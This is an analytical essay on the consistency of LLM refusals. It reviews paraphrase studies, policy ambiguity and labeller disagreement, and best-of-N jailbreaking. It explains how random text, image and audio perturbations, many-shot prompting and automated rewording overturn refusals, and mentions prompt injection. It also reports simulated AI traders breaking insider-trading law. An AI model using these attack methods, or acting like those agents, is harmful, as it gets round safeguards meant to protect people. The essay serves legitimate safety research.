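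Even when a phrasing always gets an answer, the model may be wrong to give one. The open model had no web search, and only 4% of the doctors it recommended matched a clinician in the right city. Even those matches were coincidences due to common names. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that a model without search should refuse such questions. If they are right, the model should have refused every phrasing.

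### Paraphrases across many models

Larger collections of paraphrases cover more requests but control the meaning less tightly. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) started with 2,000 harmless requests that resemble risky ones and generated five paraphrases of each. At temperature zero, Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5% of the prompts. The team then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered, and scored how far the model's token-level signals differed between them. The score was high for 41% of Mistral 7B's refusals, 21% of Mistral Nemo's and 0.4% of Qwen 3 8B's.

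Anonto and colleagues conclude that a model's overall refusal rate can hide how inconsistently it treats similar prompts. That is plausible, but their score is weak evidence for it. The score rises when two prompts differ more, so a high score may partly mean that the answered prompt was a poor paraphrase of the refused one. Their filter for meaning was also loose, accepting any paraphrase with a similarity of at least 0.60, where identical texts score 1.

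Wording seems to matter less in newer models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models harmless classification tasks in nine phrasings at temperature zero, and asked the models to answer as people of various backgrounds. Open-ended phrasings drew more refusals than those that demanded a label. Both the phrasing and the assigned background had less influence in more capable models. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Wording can have very little effect on refusals when a model almost never refuses. However, Gemma 2 refused more often than the original Gemma, so newer models don't always refuse less.

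### Twenty-five variants of a harmful request

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, used requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for ransom notes and malicious code. The model under test, either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, had refused each one. Heverin then wrote 25 variants of each request, for example by giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical, and labelled every reply by hand.

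| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 65 | 66 |
| Variants refused | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Requests with at least one full or partial answer | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Answer rate, ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Answer rate, malware code | 0% | 0% |

The answers were concentrated in a minority of requests. If every variant had the same 5% chance of being answered, around 70% of the requests would have been answered at least once in 25 tries. Only about 30% were, and on average those were answered in four of their 25 variants. A request's content also mattered much more than the type of rewording, which had a statistically detectable but very small effect.

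Some of Heverin's variants change the meaning of the request, although the paper describes them as preserving it. One type added limits, such as asking only for a high-level description, and another made the request more abstract. A general explanation of how ransomware notes are written may be an acceptable answer. Heverin also doesn't report repeating the original wording 25 times. A model that answers four of 25 variants might have answered the original wording just as often, so the study shows that these refusals are unreliable but not that the rewording caused the change.

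### A trading agent that breaks the law under one company name

Changes in surface wording produced much larger swings in a simulation of insider trading, which tests whether an AI agent breaks a rule rather than whether a model refuses a request. The model acts as a trader for a struggling firm, receives a tip based on inside information, and either trades on it or doesn't. The testers varied names, punctuation, formatting and phrasing in 36 ways and ran each version 300 times on seven models. Three models went from no violations under one version to violations in 70% to 88% of runs under another. The GPT and Claude models in the test did not break the law under any version.

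Some of the rewrites also altered small details, such as the size of a loss. Changing the firm's name gives a cleaner comparison. Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 43% of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. That gap is too large to be due to chance, since with 300 runs per name, each rate has a margin of error of about 6 points.

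*History Anchors* (2026) reports an equally large change. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose no unsafe actions in 100 scenarios. When the prompt included one extra sentence instructing them to stay consistent with earlier steps, which had been harmful, they chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time. This change has a simpler explanation, because the extra sentence was a new instruction and the models followed it. That is a serious safety problem, but it isn't evidence that the models respond differently to equivalent wordings.

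### Strict models are not always hard to talk round

Liu and colleagues tested whether models that refuse more often are also more resistant to rewording. They used 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics, in categories such as election manipulation and press censorship. For each request that a model refused, an automated search tried up to 64 rewordings. A rewording counted as a success only if a judge found that the reply fully satisfied the original request, which guards against counting answers to an easier question.

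The table sets the results in English beside each model's refusal rate on a separate set of 58 political requests in plain wording.

| Model | Plain requests refused | Refusals overturned by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 67.6% |
| Doubao | 96.6% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 73.6% |
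| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 87.5% |

Across these eight models, Liu and colleagues found essentially no relationship between strictness and robustness. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max refused the same share of the plain requests, but the search overturned eight times as many of Qwen's refusals. It also overturned more than two thirds of the refusals from Doubao, the strictest model.

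These results are preliminary, and "rewording" here includes assigning the model a persona, translating the request and disguising parts of it. The search also chose each step based on what had worked so far, so an ordinary user who rephrases once or twice would succeed much less often. The figures also depend on language. The search overturned 87.5% of DeepSeek's refusals in English but 26.6% in French, while Claude's figure rose from 8.3% in English to 17.6% in French. The main finding is still useful for anyone choosing a model, because a refusal rate measured on plain requests gives little idea of how many of those refusals rewording can overturn.

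A separate safety filter can be sensitive to wording too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a model that rates the safety of text, on different phrasings of a polite refusal. The average scores barely differed, but for some prompts a rewording moved the score by more than 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale, even though every version was a harmless refusal.

### Whether wording is evidence of intent

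One objection applies to nearly all of these experiments. People with different intentions tend to choose different words, so a model that responds to wording may be responding to real evidence. Suppose one in ten people who send a certain borderline request mean harm, and they are 1.5 times as likely as the others to use a particular word. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{word})}{P(\text{no harm}\mid\text{word})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 1.5 = \frac{1}{6}$$

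The word raises the probability of harmful intent from 10% to about 14%. If the policy is to refuse above 12%, the model should refuse the request when it contains this word and answer it when it contains the synonym. Weak evidence is enough to change the correct decision when a request is close to the threshold.

The checks on meaning in the synonym experiment establish that two requests ask for the same thing, but not whether the same kind of person would send both. Human readers also seem to respond to wording. In a small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harm of two pairs of equivalent prompts on a 100-point scale. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between the two wordings, although only one pair showed a statistically clear difference.

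The objection doesn't apply when the harm is in the content itself. If a policy forbids reproducing a song's full lyrics for anyone, neither the sender's intentions nor the choice between "type out" and "write out" is relevant. The objection matters most for requests that are acceptable from some people and dangerous from others.

For those requests, an experimenter can change a detail that has no bearing on intent. The firm's name in the trading simulation was such a detail, though the outcome there wasn't a refusal. Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated harm word to the end of requests that the models often answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. For Qwen3.5-4B, they also looked at only the cases where the model, asked in a separate chat, could reliably pick out the word that didn't belong. Refusals still rose by 33 points. A stray word is poor evidence of bad intent, and in a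 related test on harmless requests, nearly all the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. The model was therefore probably misreading the request, not assessing the person.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether evidence of good intent reduces refusals. They tried 24 words that suggest a legitimate setting, such as education or professional work, but no group of these words reduced refusals by a statistically significant amount. Words that only asked for a literary style reduced refusals by 19 points on harmful requests and 30 points on harmless ones. If the model were estimating intent, the words suggesting a legitimate setting should have had the larger effect. However, the study tested only one small model, and a single added word is weak evidence of purpose.

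*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) used full statements of purpose. Small models refused more often when the prompt said that the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court, even though a lawyer's involvement ought to make a request about a criminal case look more legitimate. Paraphrasing the lawyer statement barely changed the result in Llama (11 and 12 refusals out of 200), so the claim itself caused the increase. In another model, Apertus, the paraphrase raised refusals from 34 to 57, so the wording had an effect in addition to that of the claim.

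Measurements inside the models also suggest that refusal can change without a new judgment about harm. *HARC* (2026) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, which diverge most in the model's later layers. In principle, a rewording could suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 cases in which a model refused a statement but stopped refusing after the prompt first questioned the statement and then affirmed it again. Removing the remaining internal difference restored the refusal in 12 of them. The study selected those cases because they showed the mismatch, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

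Even where wording is good evidence of ordinary users' intent, it is a weak defence against attackers. Someone who means harm and gets a refusal can easily replace the suspicious word and ask again. Once attackers learn which words trigger refusals, they stop using them, and the people still refused are mostly those who had no reason to choose their words carefully.

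## Why the variation gathers where the policy is unclear

Larsen found unstable decisions on 89% of the copyright requests and on none of the self-harm requests. Unclear rules are a likely reason. OpenAI's policy, for example, doesn't specify how many lines of a song a model may quote, so whoever labels the training examples has to choose a limit. If labellers choose different limits and training averages their labels, the model may learn a middling probability of answering.

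There is good evidence that unclear rules produce conflicting labels. Whether conflicting labels produce an intermediate probability depends on how the developer trains the model. The claim that an ambiguous rule leads to an unstable decision through both steps is still an inference.

### How conflicting labels could lead to flips

Developers train models on example conversations that people or other models have labelled. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. The dataset came without detailed labelling guidelines, so each model had to apply its own standard for "unsafe".

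An unclear rule is only one possible cause of disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues also studied how 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, and inferred which features led each person to choose "unsafe". Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, when they were supposed to rate the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions did not settle. Raters of different ages and education levels also differed in what they considered harmful. Better training for raters would fix the first problem and a clearer rule would fix the second, but differences in values would remain.

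*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether unclear rules cause disagreement. A panel of models judged whether rules had been followed in 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules made the judges agree more often, and so did telling them how to interpret a rule. This shows that the wording of a rule causes some of the disagreement. The experiment measured only the judgments, so any effect on a model trained on them is inferred.

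The next step is partly a matter of mathematics. Suppose a share q of the labels for requests like the teacher's favour answering. If the developer trains the model to imitate the labels, the usual measure of error is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

If a fraction q of the labels for a request favour answering, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when p, the model's probability of answering, equals q. A 60–40 split in favour of answering would therefore give a p of 0.6, and two attempts would disagree 48% of the time. Even if each request has only one label, the same averaging happens when labellers disagree about similar requests that the model can't tell apart.

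Reward-based training can give a very different result. A reward model learns from the labels to score replies, and the main model learns to produce replies with high scores without moving too far from its starting behaviour. For a choice between one answer and one refusal, and a standard reward model, the best solution is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here p₀ is the probability of answering before this training, and β is how strongly the training pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. If p₀ is 0.5 and q is 0.6, a β of 1 gives a p of 0.6, but a β of 0.1 gives 0.98. Training with a small β can thus turn a narrow majority among labellers into an almost fixed decision. If the labels split evenly, p stays at p₀ whatever β is.

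Developers often settle disagreements among labelers by majority vote before training, which replaces a 60–40 split with a single label. Similar requests may still get opposite labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes reward models built to represent a spread of opinions instead. Disagreement among labelers can therefore leave a model undecided, but it doesn't always do so.

### Forcing a policy's principles into conflict

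If unclear rules make models' behaviour vary, that variation should help to locate them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's Model Spec in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a model wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values, plus versions in which the user already leaned towards one of them. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. The process produced more than 410,000 usable requests.

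Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value gave the larger figure. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially.

The team then checked whether disagreement predicted defects in the policy. Three evaluator models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the full Model Spec and judged replies from five OpenAI models. A reply failed if most evaluators called it non-compliant or ambiguous. When the five models reply very differently and all of them fail, the policy may leave no acceptable reply. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and on 9.7% of those with the most.

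Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one model passed about 90% of the time. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues read some of the failures and found a recurring conflict between the principle of assuming good intentions and the restrictions on risky information. When a risky request might come from a legitimate researcher, a model can break the restrictions by answering or the principle by refusing.

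The evaluators often disagreed about what the policy required. Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1%, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Pairs of evaluators agreed on about 72% of replies on average, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for three or more raters, was 0.42, indicating moderate agreement.

In one dispute, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini rated the refusal compliant because the policy lets a model push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude rated it a violation because the policy lets users have their own text transformed. A developer who used both evaluators to label training data would get opposite labels for the same refusal.

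The experiment used one score per model for each request, so it measured differences between models and not flips within one.

### Searching the text for contradictions

Model behaviour is also an unreliable guide to defects in a policy, as Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. Models may disagree because their developers trained them differently or used different versions of the policy. Models may also all resolve a contradiction the same way, leaving no disagreement to notice.

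Xie and colleagues audited the text of the Model Spec released on 18 August 2026. They divided it into 405 rules and recorded when each rule applies, what it requires and which examples or exceptions affect it. Comparing every pair would have meant more than 80,000 checks, so they grouped related rules into 32 sets. All the rules in a set had the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already specifies which rule takes precedence when rules at different levels conflict.

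Claude Opus 5 checked each set five times. To report a contradiction, it had to describe a concrete situation where both rules apply, explain why no reply could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict. The checks produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. Without the requirement to prove each contradiction, the same model reported 221 candidates, but only three were real.

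One of the five contradictions arises when a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" because a program will read the output. One rule requires the translation without comment, and another requires pointing out the false premise. The other four concern legally required omissions, corrections to code, fictional speeches that defend abuses, and reassurance that amounts to flattery.

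None of the five contradictions that the audit found in OpenAI's Model Spec concerns whether to refuse a dangerous request, although when to decline and how much of a request to fulfil was the audit's largest topic, with 93 rules. This suggests that contradictions between rules of equal authority are not the main source of unstable refusals. The audit did not look for vagueness. For example, "respect creators' rights" and "be helpful" don't contradict each other, but they leave unclear whether the model should quote a song's second verse. OpenAI has reorganised the Model Spec since the audit, so some of the five contradictions may be gone.

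### The same biology prompts across 19 models

*RefusalBench* lets researchers compare clear and unclear cases. Weidener and colleagues arranged its 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group ask for the same kind of research task and differ mainly in the protein involved. The benign version uses a human protein with no security concerns, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from the most tightly controlled organisms. The team assigned these tiers using official risk lists and database labels instead of judging each prompt.

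Overall refusal rates on these identical prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The last column of the table shows how much more often each model refused dual-use prompts than benign ones.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Dual-use minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 points |
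| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 67.1 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

Grok 4.20 comes closest to the expected pattern. It refused few benign prompts, about half of the borderline ones and many of the dual-use ones. Most of the other models don't fit this pattern. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, and GPT-5.5 refused borderline prompts slightly less often than benign ones.

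The models also differed as much in the dual-use tier as in the borderline tier. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, seven models refused all 75 attempts and three refused only one. Unclear rules can't explain a split that wide on clear cases. Much of the variation between models must come from how strict each developer chose to be or how well the training worked.

Refusal rates also don't show whether an answer was full or partial. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely refused dual-use prompts outright, but 64.3% of its replies to them were partial answers with caveats. Nine of the 18 frontier models combined a low refusal rate with a substantial share of partial answers.

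SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives better support for the idea that mistakes cluster near the boundary between permitted and prohibited requests. It tested models on one set of biology questions they should refuse and another they should answer. Most models answered nearly all of the permitted questions, and the ones they wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous areas of knowledge rather than about plainly harmless biology.

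### Topic bans and stated intent in cybersecurity

Some rules produce inconsistent decisions because they depend on the wrong features of a request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) criticises two common approaches, banning whole topics and relying on the user's stated purpose. The paper comes mainly from Irregular, an AI security company.

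A topic ban applies the same rule to very different requests. For example, three standard frameworks for classifying attacks put two requests about making software start automatically in the same category, but experts rated one as low risk and the other as medium. The low-risk request was for an ordinary Windows computer, where this is routine, and the other was for a specialised network device, where misuse is harder to detect. A ban on the category blocks ordinary administrators, while an informal exception for legitimate work makes the model's decision depend on a guess about who is asking.

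Relying on stated intent has the opposite problem, because it leads models to treat requests for the same actions differently. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage, with different preambles. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other. An attacker can leave out a revealing preamble, just as they can avoid suspicious words, so a policy that depends on stated intent offers little protection.

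The team proposes rating the technical content of a request on five properties and ignoring the stated purpose:

- how much of an attack the reply would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the reply would supply
- how much the reply would help defenders
- how often legitimate users make such a request

A developer can then write a rule based on the ratings. The paper's strictest example allows a request only if the potential harm is low and the benefit to defenders is at least moderate. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the paper, contrasts this with simply asking "is this offensive?"

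Once the ratings are fixed, the decision is the same every time. The remaining uncertainty is in the ratings, and experts disagreed about some of those too, such as how much expertise a task requires. But a disagreement over one rating changes the decision only if it moves the request across a cut-off, and a developer can combine several experts' ratings in advance. The paper illustrates the framework with examples and doesn't measure whether a model trained on it changes its decisions less often on repeated requests. Rating each request separately also misses an attack split into many innocent-looking steps.

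### Being unsure without deciding at random

Suppose labellers split 60–40 in favour of giving the teacher the second verse, and the trained model gives it 60% of the time. Some would call this a fault, others a fair reflection of an open question.

There is a reasonable case for the second view. He et al. point out that lawmakers sometimes choose broad standards over rigid rules because they can't foresee every case. People also disagree about harm for reasons that clarification wouldn't remove. Oesterling et al. warn that a majority vote can erase minority views, and a fixed decision to answer gives the 40% no influence.

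But each teacher gets either the verse or a refusal, not a 60–40 reply, and so doesn't learn that the question is open. Some of the labels may also be mistakes by raters who misunderstood the task, and a model that reproduces those mistakes isn't representing anyone's values. Broad standards work in law partly because courts follow precedent and hear appeals, and He and colleagues find that AI training largely lacks both practices.

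The dispute is easier to settle if uncertainty about the rule is kept separate from randomness in applying it. Let u be the probability that the policy, properly interpreted, permits the answer, and p the probability that the model gives it. The chance of a wrong decision is

$$p(1-u)+(1-p)u$$

If u, the probability that answering is right, is 0.6, always answering is wrong 40% of the time and always refusing is wrong 60% of the time. Answering at random 60% of the time is wrong 48% of the time, which is worse than always answering. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a wrong refusal, always refusing becomes the best choice. However harmful each error is, expected harm changes linearly with p, the probability of answering, so randomizing never does less expected harm than the better of the two fixed decisions.

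A model can be uncertain about a rule and still decide the same way each time. Its replies can also reflect that uncertainty consistently, for example by always quoting two lines of a requested text and summarising the rest. Sampling turns the uncertainty into random variation in the model's decisions.

Randomness can be useful when a failed attempt carries a penalty. Random ticket inspections deter people from travelling without a ticket because those who are caught pay a fine. An attacker usually loses almost nothing when a prompt is refused, so occasional refusals are a weak deterrent.

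The Claude models in *RefusalBench* show that a model can decide consistently even where developers disagree about which requests to refuse. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were almost always consistent, though a filter may be responsible. Opus 4.7 was stricter than Opus 4.6. Of 703 matched attempts, 112 changed from an answer to a refusal and only one changed the other way.

That change also shows that a model can consistently make the wrong decision. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were in the benign tier. Such mistakes are at least easy to find, because one attempt is enough to reveal them.

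## What best-of-N experiments did and found

A best-of-N attack succeeds if at least one of N attempts produces a harmful answer. The attacker only has to send prompts and read the replies.

To measure such an attack, a tester has to count requests instead of replies. ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts, is the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model answers at least once within N attempts:

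$$\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}s_b(N)$$

Here B is the set of requests, and s_b(N) is 1 if at least one of the N attempts at request b succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 100 requests and gets 100 harmful answers in all, so that 1% of attempts succeed. ASR@100 is 100% if each request got one of those answers, but only 1% if a single request got all of them.

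A tester who has stored M attempts at a request, k of them successful, can also work out the success rate for a smaller N. The chance that a random N of the stored attempts include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

If 5 of 100 attempts succeed, a random sample of ten has a 42% chance of including at least one success. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Depth, Not Breadth*, but warn that it describes a real attack only if the attempts differ. In part of an early version of their experiment, the prompt stayed the same and the model ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so the hundred replies to each request were in effect one attempt repeated a hundred times. They recommend counting the distinct replies to catch this error.

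### Ten thousand attempts at 159 requests

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known results in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.) They used 159 requests from HarmBench that ask for harmful content outright. They left out copyright requests, the topic on which Larsen found decisions least consistent, so most of the 159 are clearly harmful rather than borderline.

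Each attempt applied random surface changes to the request. In text, a program scrambled letters, changed capitalization and altered occasional characters, while keeping the request readable. For models that accept images, it put the request in a picture and varied the lettering and background. For models that accept speech, it varied features such as speed, pitch and background noise. GPT-4o judged each reply, and the attack on a request stopped at the first reply judged harmful or at a fixed limit (10,000 attempts for text).

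When asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 requests (0.6%). Within 10,000 varied attempts per request, it answered 78% of the requests at least once.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
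| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

The first hundred attempts produced more than half of the successes on the Claude and GPT models. Hughes and colleagues estimated that 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost about $9, including the judge. The full 10,000 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $1,350.

The attack worked less well through images than through text. With up to 7,200 image attempts, it succeeded on 33% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% of requests to GPT-4o. Through speech, it succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o's voice version.

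The figures for N below 10,000 are probably somewhat too high. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack once and simulated further runs by shuffling the recorded attempts. If a request first got a harmful answer on attempt 1,000, it has a 10% chance of getting one within the first 100 attempts of a shuffled run, even though the first 100 real attempts all failed. Requests answered within 100 real attempts are also answered within 100 in every shuffled run, so they don't offset the error. The figures at N = 10,000 don't have this problem.

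Judging errors may have made the final figures too low. The researchers read every reply that GPT-4o had flagged and reclassified the false alarms as failures, but each false alarm had already ended the attack on that request before all the attempts were used. On the other hand, they counted a reply as harmful if it gave relevant information, even incomplete information, though they describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

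These results are hard to explain as reasonable responses to evidence about the user. A lawyer or a teacher may phrase a request differently from a criminal, but scrambled letters suggest, if anything, that someone is trying to get past a filter. A model that judged intent well would be at least as strict with the garbled version as with the original.

### Why varied attempts beat plain repetition

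Hughes and colleagues also sent each request unchanged 500 times, at a temperature of 1, to measure how much the surface changes add. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, plain repetition succeeded on about 7% of the requests, while attempts with surface changes succeeded on about 24%.

The paper also highlights Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Varied attempts succeeded on 22 times as many requests as plain repetition for one of these models and 3.5 times as many for the other. The text attributes the larger gain to GPT-4o, but the success rates it gives for the two models are nearly the reverse of those in the paper's results table. If the text swapped the names, plain repetition succeeded on about 2.5% of requests to Sonnet and 19% to GPT-4o.

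At temperature zero, repeating the same prompt achieved almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, because a model's replies hardly vary at that setting. Attempts that varied the prompt still worked. Over 10,000 such attempts, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the success rate by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models. Varying the prompt therefore accounts for most of the attack's success, and random sampling adds to it.

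Random changes help the attacker, even though some of them presumably make a refusal more likely, because p, the probability of an answer, can rise much further than it can fall when it is already close to zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 1 in 10,000 for the plain wording of a request and for 499 out of every 500 altered versions, and 0.4 for the other altered version. The average p for altered versions is then about 9 in 10,000, so an attacker who uses a new version each time gets answers about nine times as often as one who repeats the plain wording. Most of those answers come from the rare version with the high p.

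If this picture is right, a prompt that has worked once should work again fairly often, but far from always. In the invented example, it would work again about 36% of the time. Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending each successful text prompt 100 more times. At a temperature of 1, the share of harmful replies ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper gives several different averages, but the six figures in its table average 29%.

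These rates are low for an attacker who wants a dependable prompt, but they are much higher than the success rate of a typical altered version. More than half of the requests that Sonnet eventually answered took over 50 attempts. If every version of a request had the same p, a successful prompt would work again no more often than any other. The versions must therefore differ a lot in p, and the attack tends to stop at one with a relatively high p.

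At temperature zero, prompts that had succeeded once worked again 33% of the time on average across the six models, and most of them worked either almost every time or almost never. The prompts that almost never worked had probably succeeded the first time by chance. For those that worked almost every time, the change in the text had made a harmful answer the model's usual reply.

The successful prompts don't seem to share a feature that an attacker could copy. Hughes and colleagues gave the models lists of prompts that had worked and prompts that had failed and asked them to describe each list, but the descriptions revealed no difference. The researchers also didn't find that particular changes suited particular kinds of request. The attack exploits random sampling and the variation in a model's responses to altered inputs, rather than any special wording. Blocking the exact prompts that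 worked would achieve little, because further random changes would produce new ones.

Garbled text may also raise p slightly for every version, perhaps because safety training includes few garbled requests. Hughes and colleagues attribute the effect to added variety, but comparing plain with altered prompts can't rule out a rise in p across all versions. The rate at which successful prompts work again shows only that some versions are much better than others.

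Anything else that raises p makes the attack faster. Hughes and colleagues combined the attack with many-shot jailbreaking, an older technique that puts many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the real one. Many-shot jailbreaking alone succeeded on 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination succeeded on 74% within a few hundred attempts, while random changes alone needed 6,000 attempts to reach that rate.

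### Requests that are hard for every model

Hughes and colleagues also ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they repeated the attack on GPT-4o mini with different random changes, the rankings correlated at 0.78 and 0.86. The order of difficulty was therefore almost as consistent between different models as between repeated attacks on the same model.

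The number of attempts a request needed was much less predictable than its rank. The same request often took ten or a hundred times as many attempts on one model as on another. The rankings agreed less well (0.3 to 0.5) for a version of Llama 3 with an added defence called circuit breaking, which suggests that this defence protects against a different mix of requests.

Developers may train hardest against the same topics, which would make the same requests difficult across models. Judging may also contribute, since a vague reply can count as harmful for one request and useless for another. Either way, a success rate depends heavily on which requests are in the test set, so two published success rates are comparable only if they come from the same set.

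Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a confirmed harmful answer to 35 of the 159 requests. For the requests among these that got the full 10,000 attempts, the average p over altered versions is probably below 0.0003, but an attacker who made more attempts might still succeed.

### What is known about current models

No one seems to have published the share of harmful requests that current frontier models answer within N randomly altered attempts. The models in the 2024 experiment are several generations old, so its 78% and 89% figures don't show what the attack would achieve today.

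Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on three small open models without added defences, making 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 92% to Qwen 2.5 7B and 62% to Gemma 2 9B, although only 4% to 17% of individual attempts worked. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used up to about 10,000 attempts on medium-sized open models and got harmful answers to most of the requests. It disputes the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their results. The study did not include frontier models because it lacked the computing power and the developers' terms of service forbid such tests.

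For harmful requests to recent commercial models, the closest evidence comes from attacks in which another model rewrites the request after each failure. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded the step at which each attack first succeeded. With one such method, 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, there were few new successes.

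The study concludes that further refinement brings diminishing returns. That is plausible for this kind of attack, but a few steps of rewriting can't show what thousands of attempts would do, because attacks always succeed on the easy requests first. In the 2024 experiment, most of the successes on Claude and GPT models also came within the first hundred attempts, yet Sonnet's success rate still rose from 41% to 78% after that.

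Most published success rates by number of attempts are for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email telling the agent to forward private messages. The agent fails by obeying a stranger rather than by answering a user it should have refused. These attacks are also carefully designed, whereas Hughes and colleagues made random changes. The figures show how repetition helps an attacker, but they can't replace the missing ones.

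Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published in September 2026, has the most detail. It includes a benchmark of 1,804 attacks selected from public contests, which the security company Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute and others. An attack had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

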